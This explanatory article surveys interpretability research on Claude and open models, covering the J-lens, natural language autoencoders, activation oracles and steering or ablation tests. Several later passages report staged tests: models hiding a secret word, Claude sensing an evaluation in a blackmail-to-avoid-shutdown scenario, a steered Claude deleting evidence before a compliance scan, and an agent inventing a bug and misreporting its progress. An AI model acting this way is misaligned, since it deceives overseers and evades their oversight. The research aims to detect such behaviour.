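To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, the researchers swap one concept for another. Suppose the J-lens direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1, 2). It contains spider at strength 3 and ant at strength 1. Exchanging the two strengths means removing 2 of spider and adding 2 of ant:

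(3, 1, 2) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 3, 2)

The last number, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays at 2. Real J-lens directions are not perpendicular, so the researchers first solve for the two strengths that together fit the activation best. The model then continues its computation from the edited activation.

### Reporting a choice

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens's list, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories, using replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the swap moved the replacement into the top five.

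This alone proves little, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. For the control, the researchers started from representations they had found without the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space part and the rest, and gave both parts the same strength in the swap.

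| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 6 to 7% | 59% |
| Rest of the concept | about 93% | 5% |

When they also held the J-space strengths at their original values, the 5% fell to zero. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has almost no effect on which concept it reports, and that small effect goes through the J-space.

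### Silent arithmetic

The model can also keep something in its J-space that it has no reason to write. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model wrote only that sentence, but partway through "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

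Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. Just mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. A word on the list is therefore poor evidence that the model is deliberately pursuing the idea, especially if the word is in the prompt.

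### Intermediate steps in reasoning

The stronger evidence that the J-space affects Claude's answers comes from questions with an unstated step. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

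The spider direction might have contained part of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly instead of the step before it. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

A second control again used representations found without the J-lens, this time by averaging activations over varied prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. The J-space part held only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-space part of the original concept was held fixed. This result is harder to dismiss than the one for reports, because averaging doesn't select directions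 for their role in reasoning.

The steps in longer chains of reasoning appeared in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. The J-lens also detected planned rhymes, like those that attribution graphs had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the list contained "fight", and the model then wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

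The model can use the same direction to answer several kinds of question. Swapping France for China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the Chinese ones. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. In most failures, the original concept had scored weakly on the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

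### What bypasses the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French on the tokens of the question that followed. The model said French when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

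"Spanish" was on the J-lens's list in all of these tasks, even the two that the swap didn't affect. So the J-lens can correctly list information that the model has but isn't using, at least not in that form. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer from the AI company that hosts many open models, describes this as two routes to the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one.

To continue text with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens's lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap covered every token, so the model can't have avoided it by looking back at unedited text, as it may have done in the Spanish experiment.

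The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model was still nearly as good at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

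Gurnee and colleagues summarise the pattern as flexible thinking inside the J-space and automatic processing outside it. This summary fits their experiments, but they chose tasks for which the distinction was clear, and they have no way to predict whether a new task will use the J-space. So an investigator can't assume that the step that caused a mistake can be read from the J-space.

### How much fits at once

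The figure of 25 directions overstates how many separate ideas the J-space holds, because several words can express one idea. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, the J-lens listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To measure how many ideas the J-space can hold, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of those words the J-lens ranked in its top 25 at each comma.

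When the words had nothing in common, only about six of those read so far were present at any time across all layers, with one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, almost the whole list was present after the model had read the first few items, including words it hadn't reached yet. If the list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The model was probably representing the category, which the J-lens could only show as a set of its members. Finding "submarine" in the J-lens output is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is thinking about submarines, because it may be representing an idea that the neighbouring words share.

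### Reading unstated assessments

Many of the words on the lists were judgements about the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-lens listed "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. In another example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. Before the user had finished, the list contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safe". An earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, gave words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

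The J-lens can also show a conflict that doesn't appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then wrote the start of a reply that picked the option the model had rejected. "BUT" was prominent on the lens's list, far more so than when the reply picked the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in a staged blackmail test, on models with planted flaws, and on transcripts from audits.

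If the model's silent reasoning uses the same directions as its speech, changing what it would say should change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and training it only on its answers. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked it for a progress summary without interrupting it. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

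On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Nanda liked the technique but thought that researchers could have arrived at it from several other theories of how models work, so its success is little evidence about the J-space in particular.

### Limits of the lists

The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. A concept with no short name may be spread over many weak entries or be missing. Gurnee and colleagues can build directions for longer phrases, but expect that better methods are possible.

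A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If it contains "user", "lie" and "detect", the model may have noticed a user lying, or it may be considering whether a user would detect a lie from the model. The difference would matter a great deal to an investigator, and the J-lens gives no direct way to tell which is right.

The researchers couldn't make sense of the list at some layers and tokens. They don't know whether this comes from noise in the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content they failed to recognise. Even a perfect list would leave out computation that has become automatic with practice, such as counting characters to place a line break. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could come to misbehave just as automatically, and they don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour.

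### Nanda's replication

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 25 text samples and found that the method took little compute and was easy to reproduce. On a larger Qwen model, with four samples, fitting the lens took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

Nanda's team got mixed results with Qwen. Swaps only weakly changed the model's reports of a chosen item, and telling it what to think about had a moderate effect. The J-lens found English intermediate concepts behind answers in other languages, and swapping them worked. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the experiment couldn't show that Qwen used the intermediate step. This may be because the questions involved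 closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thought the cause might be mistakes by his team or the use of a weaker model.

Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, and he is convinced that models have some kind of working memory that the J-lens partly reveals. The swaps in multi-step reasoning persuaded him most in the Anthropic work, but they replicated least well on Qwen. The case for a J-space that does the reasoning is therefore much stronger for Claude than for language models in general.

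Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and his team also found that the J-lens listed several meaning "what does this mean" on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from the directions for these tokens made it miss puns more often. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that an English vocabulary of mostly single words may leave out a lot.

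Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting explanations that an investigator hadn't considered and less good at confirming them. He expects many false positives, both from the method and from people misreading the lists, and would like someone to measure the rate. Until then, the word "fake" on a list is a reason to investigate further but isn't enough to count as a finding.

### Is it a global workspace?

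The title of the Anthropic paper refers to global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain in which many specialised systems work in parallel and unconsciously. In this theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems. Like that workspace, the J-space is small, and the model can report its contents and use them for many tasks. The model's weights also fit the comparison, since the small networks inside each middle layer amplified J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones.

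Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, called the discovery a landmark. They also listed differences between the brain and a transformer. In the brain, loops of activity keep information in the workspace, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once and can loop only by writing a token and reading it back. They added that an early draft had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters human awareness.

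Gurnee and colleagues then looked for ignition by feeding Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement didn't rely on the J-lens, so it is also independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lists become readable. The neuroscientists welcomed the result but still thought ignition had not been fully shown.

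Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, found strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They were less sure that these form one connected stream, with shared rules for what enters and what it affects, because nobody has explained how information gets into the J-space. They saw still less evidence for a workspace in the full sense of the theory, which would link separate specialised modules. The doubt about a single stream matters in practice because, if different kinds of reasoning use different mechanisms, the J-lens's success on arithmetic and facts about countries is weaker evidence that it will work on an agent's plans.

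None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report, from there being something it feels like to have that information. The experiments concern only access consciousness, and Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude feels anything. Butlin and his co-authors remain highly uncertain about that question. Dehaene and Naccache expect the distinction to fade as scientists learn more about how access consciousness works.

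### Newer versions of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first third of the model contained nothing to put into words or whether the J-lens failed to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that the J-lens failed to read it. The R-lens calculates the Jacobians differently, treating some parts of each layer as constant so that errors build up less as the calculation works back from the output. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the model's second layer, while the J-lens did so only at the fourteenth. Removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions on nearly all the models tested, which is evidence that the early readings reflect information the models use. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

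In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every token in its text samples equal weight, although some produce very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give bad lists. It also includes the R-lens's changes and filters out words that appear for no good reason.

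Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but their short announcement gives no figures, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They merge the groups into one table per layer, so anyone already using the J-lens can switch without changing anything else. The output is still a ranked list of tokens, which doesn't show how the tokens fit together.

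## Can a model's activations be translated into sentences?

A sentence can show who is lying to whom, unlike a list of words such as "user", "lie" and "detect". Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained copies of Claude to describe Claude's activations in prose. They call the method a natural language autoencoder, or NLA (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers trained the models by scoring each description on how well another model could rebuild the activation from it.

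### From an activation to text and back

An NLA starts from three copies of the same language model. The first is the target model, which researchers want to understand, and its weights stay frozen. The researchers run it on some text and save the activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The second copy, the verbalizer, turns this activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers rescale the saved activation and substitute it for the placeholder's usual starting list of numbers. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. Its input never includes the text that the target model was reading.

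The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the verbalizer's passages and tries to rebuild the activation. It has just the layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final learned adjustment. The researchers report its success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

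If using the mean activation as the guess gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, which adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a series of separate word choices, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

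Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a token. So before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model predicting the next words would be thinking about. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. This stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to the writing style it had learned. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers began writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

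### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew something the activation was likely to contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores generally rose during NLA training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The researchers expect a language model given the original text to do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that an NLA can find anything a careful reader of that text would miss.

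They also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, with information hidden in the wording where a human reader couldn't see it. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, so most of the useful information was probably in the plain meaning. However, the writing got worse during training, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same.

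More training can also make descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem.

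### Why a good score doesn't guarantee a true description

A description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, the reconstruction score would stay the same even if the second part were false or missing.

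*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* shows that an NLA can score well even when almost none of its claims are plausible. The paper describes two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was thinking, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a grader judged only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims to be plausible.

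This is probably because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning does remove some useless content. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false claim that varies with the text can still help.

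The honest NLA in this experiment was also poor, with only 7.6% of its claims judged plausible at the end. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

Invented details can appear next to a correct reading. In the couplet about the carrot, the description that mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic acknowledges were nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch this error by checking the prompt, but has no similar way to check an invented claim about what Claude was planning.

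Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the reconstructor to check claims. On average, deleting a true claim about the text increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the test is too noisy to judge a single claim. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for claims that another model could verify. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, but substantially more accurate when they did it for the last 50 steps. The reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because nobody could verify them.

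### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about activations, such as whether the user is a woman, whereas an NLA describes activations without being given a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about a chatbot's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were tasks of predicting the words just before or after the activations. Like a verbalizer, the oracle receives the activations at placeholder tokens, but the researchers add them to its own activations after the second layer instead of replacing the starting lists.

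Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave users hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Without being adjusted for each new task, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four kinds of test. The alternatives included methods that only question the model.

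The oracles also guessed often, because their training never taught them to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their own oracles make up details too, and argue that a question makes this worse by suggesting a plausible answer. If an NLA mentions without prompting that a user seems Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle answering yes when asked whether they do.

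Repeating the question can filter out some guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions remained. The filter doesn't remove an error that the oracle makes every time.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

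The main objection to all these methods is that the describing model, itself a capable language model, might recover the text from the activation and then work out a plausible answer from that text. The description would then add nothing to what a person could learn by giving the text to another model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two earlier methods. These were an early form of activation oracle and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without training it to read them.

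The first test used questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the early oracle answered 64% correctly on average, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question but no activations. On a second model, the copy without activations scored 68% and the oracle 61%. Good results on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the text.

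The second test used facts that the describing model could not have learned in training. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a home country and favourites such as a food and a sport, and trained a target model on their biographies. The describing model received activations from prompts that named a person, and had to report the facts about that person. The early oracle named the right country in 72% of cases when the facts fitted the names, so that someone called Maria Silva might come from Brazil. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero with made-up countries, which suggests it had been relying on the names.

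Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the describing model, but not the target model, on the made-up facts. A faithful description should then have contained none of the facts, but the early oracle gave the right answer in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers. But even those came from the describing model, because the target had not been trained on the facts.

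This is strong evidence against trusting a description just because it is plausible or even correct, but it doesn't prove that descriptions never convey what the target knows. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version with shuffled facts, using oracles trained on models that had never seen those facts. The oracles were about 14% accurate on open models, compared with about 5% for a model with no training in reading activations. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were 35% accurate. The oracles were therefore extracting some knowledge, though most of their answers were wrong.

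Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language, using either the document or NLA descriptions of Qwen's own activations as it read the document. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. This is hard to explain if the descriptions contain only recovered text. The verbalizer may have learned to make such inferences from the Claude-written guesses in its training, but it would still need the relevant clues from the activation. The benefit would probably be small for a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three much more accurately than Qwen from the documents alone.

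Another approach removes the text's contribution to the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the same prompts to secret-word models and the original models they were built from, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Both models had read the same text, so most of its content should cancel out. NLA descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. However, the method needs a version of the model without the secret, which an investigator may not have.

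In real investigations, researchers usually build an NLA's verbalizer from the target model itself, as Anthropic did when it tested whether NLAs could expose a hidden motive in a deliberately flawed model. The verbalizer's weights then contain much of the same information as the target's, so a correct claim may come from those weights rather than from the activation. The claim would still be evidence that the fact is stored in the target's weights, but not that the target was using it at that token.

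### Reading for themes

Because some details in the descriptions are invented, Anthropic's researchers look for themes rather than relying on single claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several tokens. In their tests on claims about the text, these claims were more likely to be true. The researchers then try to confirm the theme by another method. In one case, descriptions of a language-switching fault led them to the training data behind it.

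Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting activations to Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences, but it confirmed that the description matched something in the activation that affected the rhyme.

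Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best in the cases that least need it. A researcher can check a description of a planned rhyme by changing the rhyme, or a description of a language fault by finding the bad data that caused it. If the description is that a model has a secret aim or suspects it is being tested, the researcher may have nothing to compare it with.

### Does Claude suspect that it is being tested?

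Developers test models in staged situations, but the results may be misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

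To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description for each token. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model's grades 97% of the time.

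| Transcripts | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | 26% |
| Real claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding transcripts, Claude never said it suspected it was being tested. The real conversations came from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. In a separate sample of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

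The percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count by mistake. The low rate on real conversations suggests errors are rarer than that there, but doesn't rule out such a rate on benchmark problems. The method also misses cases, since on the blackmail test it found evaluation awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it. The random tokens often missed the short passage where Claude expressed it, and even descriptions of tokens near that passage didn't mention a test.

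Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed in situations where the belief should change. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model with a direction calculated from prompts with and without a statement that it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

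Šekrst and Geld point out that the same results would appear if the activations represented something else that differs between tests and real use, such as an artificial style or a benchmark's format. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, which Claude could recognise without concluding anything about its situation. The checks are good evidence that Claude's activations contain information about tests that it doesn't mention, but weaker evidence that Claude believes it is being tested. The 26% can't be read as a measure of Claude's confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

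### Cost

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at one layer, would therefore take about 5 million generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and an agent's transcript can easily reach 100,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For the mid-sized Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

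Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped on tasks where Qwen had invented a missing record and not admitted it. The more of the invented passage the average covered, the more likely the description was to mention the invention, until the average extended past the end of the passage. On the secret-word models, any averaging made the results worse, because the word was detectable mostly at one token, where the reply began. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for can't tell in advance how much averaging is possible without making the results worse.

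## How can one tell that an internal state caused the behaviour?

Suppose an NLA's description mentions a test just before Claude declines to do something harmful. Claude may have declined because it suspected a test, or it may have suspected one but declined for another reason. To find out, researchers change that internal state while the model runs and check whether the behaviour changes too. What they can conclude depends on how they make the change, how large it is and what they compare it with.

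### Steering, ablation and swapping

The toy activation (1.8, 2.4, 1) contains Texas at strength 3 and capital city at strength 1. Let T be the Texas direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let C be a direction for California, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to it. Researchers can edit an activation h in three ways:

steering: h + α × T

ablation: h − (h · T) × T

swapping: h − (h · T − h · C) × T + (h · T − h · C) × C

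In steering, the researcher chooses the amount α of the direction to add. Ablation removes all of the direction that is present, and swapping exchanges the strengths of the two concepts.

| Edit | New activation | Texas | California | Length of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.8, 2.4, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Steering towards Texas, α = 2 | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Ablating Texas | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
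| Swapping Texas and California | (−2.4, 1.8, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |

None of the edits changes the reading for capital city. The swap also keeps the activation at its original length, so the later layers receive an input closer to what they normally process. In a real model, however, the directions overlap, so editing one concept slightly changes the readings for others.

If steering towards a state produces a behaviour, the state is sufficient for that behaviour, at least in that context and at that strength. If ablating the state stops the behaviour, the state was necessary for it. Swapping one concept for another tests a more specific prediction, because the model should give the answer that fits the new concept. For example, if Texas is swapped for California, the model should name the state capital as Sacramento instead of Austin. A model merely damaged by the edit would be unlikely to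 give that answer.

Showing that a state is sufficient to produce a behaviour doesn't show that it did so in a particular case. A lit match is enough to start a house fire, but a particular fire may have started another way. Ablation comes closer to identifying the cause in a particular case, but it can miss a real cause when the model has a second route to the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a memorised shortcut, so it might still have answered "Austin" without the Texas step.

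Whether a state is necessary also depends on the task and the layer. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The researchers asked it to name either the concept (here, France) or something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's J-lens direction in layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to give the concept when asked for something else. In layers 75 to 92, the same ablation made Claude less likely to give the concept in either task. The model apparently uses the earlier representation to avoid a word and the later one to say it.

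### Following an effect through the model

When researchers edit part of an activation, the rest of it stays unchanged only at that layer. Every later layer then computes something different, and the effect may reach the output by a route the researchers didn't expect. They can trace the route by holding some later activations at their original values.

Mohapatra and Bassett did this in their experiments on networks of connected points. They edited the activations for one fact, such as whether A connects to B. With that edit in place, they reset selected activations at a later layer to their values from a run without the edit. If the edit then affects the answer less, part of its effect passed through the activations they reset. For comparison, they also made changes of the same size by shuffling the numbers in the real change and flipping some of their signs.

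### Comparison with other edits of the same size

Any large enough disturbance to a model's internal state can change what the model does. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. If those have the same effect, the original result is only weak evidence that the concept they were studying caused the behaviour.

However, a random direction can be too weak a comparison. Claude's middle layers amplify J-lens directions much more than random ones, so two edits of equal length can disturb the later layers very differently. A stricter comparison uses other meaningful directions. In the experiment with the implied concepts, the researchers also suppressed a different concept of the same kind by the same amount. This made Claude slightly worse at avoiding the word, but suppressing the right concept had a much larger effect.

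The same approach works for components of a model, such as attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the tokens of the user's message, the model reported lightning. It didn't write the word earlier in its reply, so the direction wasn't simply making it say "lightning". When they switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens directions between tokens, the model reported the added concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate.

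### How an edit can mislead

A strong edit can push activations outside the model's normal range, so the resulting behaviour may never occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on testing that model, includes a possible example. Claude played a company's AI assistant that had been leaking the company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention suspecting a test. When the researchers steered its activations away from a direction associated with being tested, it worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files.

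The steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves on such tests without steering. Anthropic suggested that the steering might have made Claude take every available action without considering the ethics, or might have impaired its reasoning. In either case, the deletion would be poor evidence about what an unimpaired Claude does when it believes a situation is real.

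Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that didn't noticeably degrade the output, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it probably exaggerates the effect's size. A filter for garbled output would also miss bad reasoning written in fluent text.

A direction may also represent more than the researchers intend. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Steering a model towards desperation might therefore make it treat the user as desperate. If it then broke a rule, the cause might be sympathy for the user rather than the model's own desperation.

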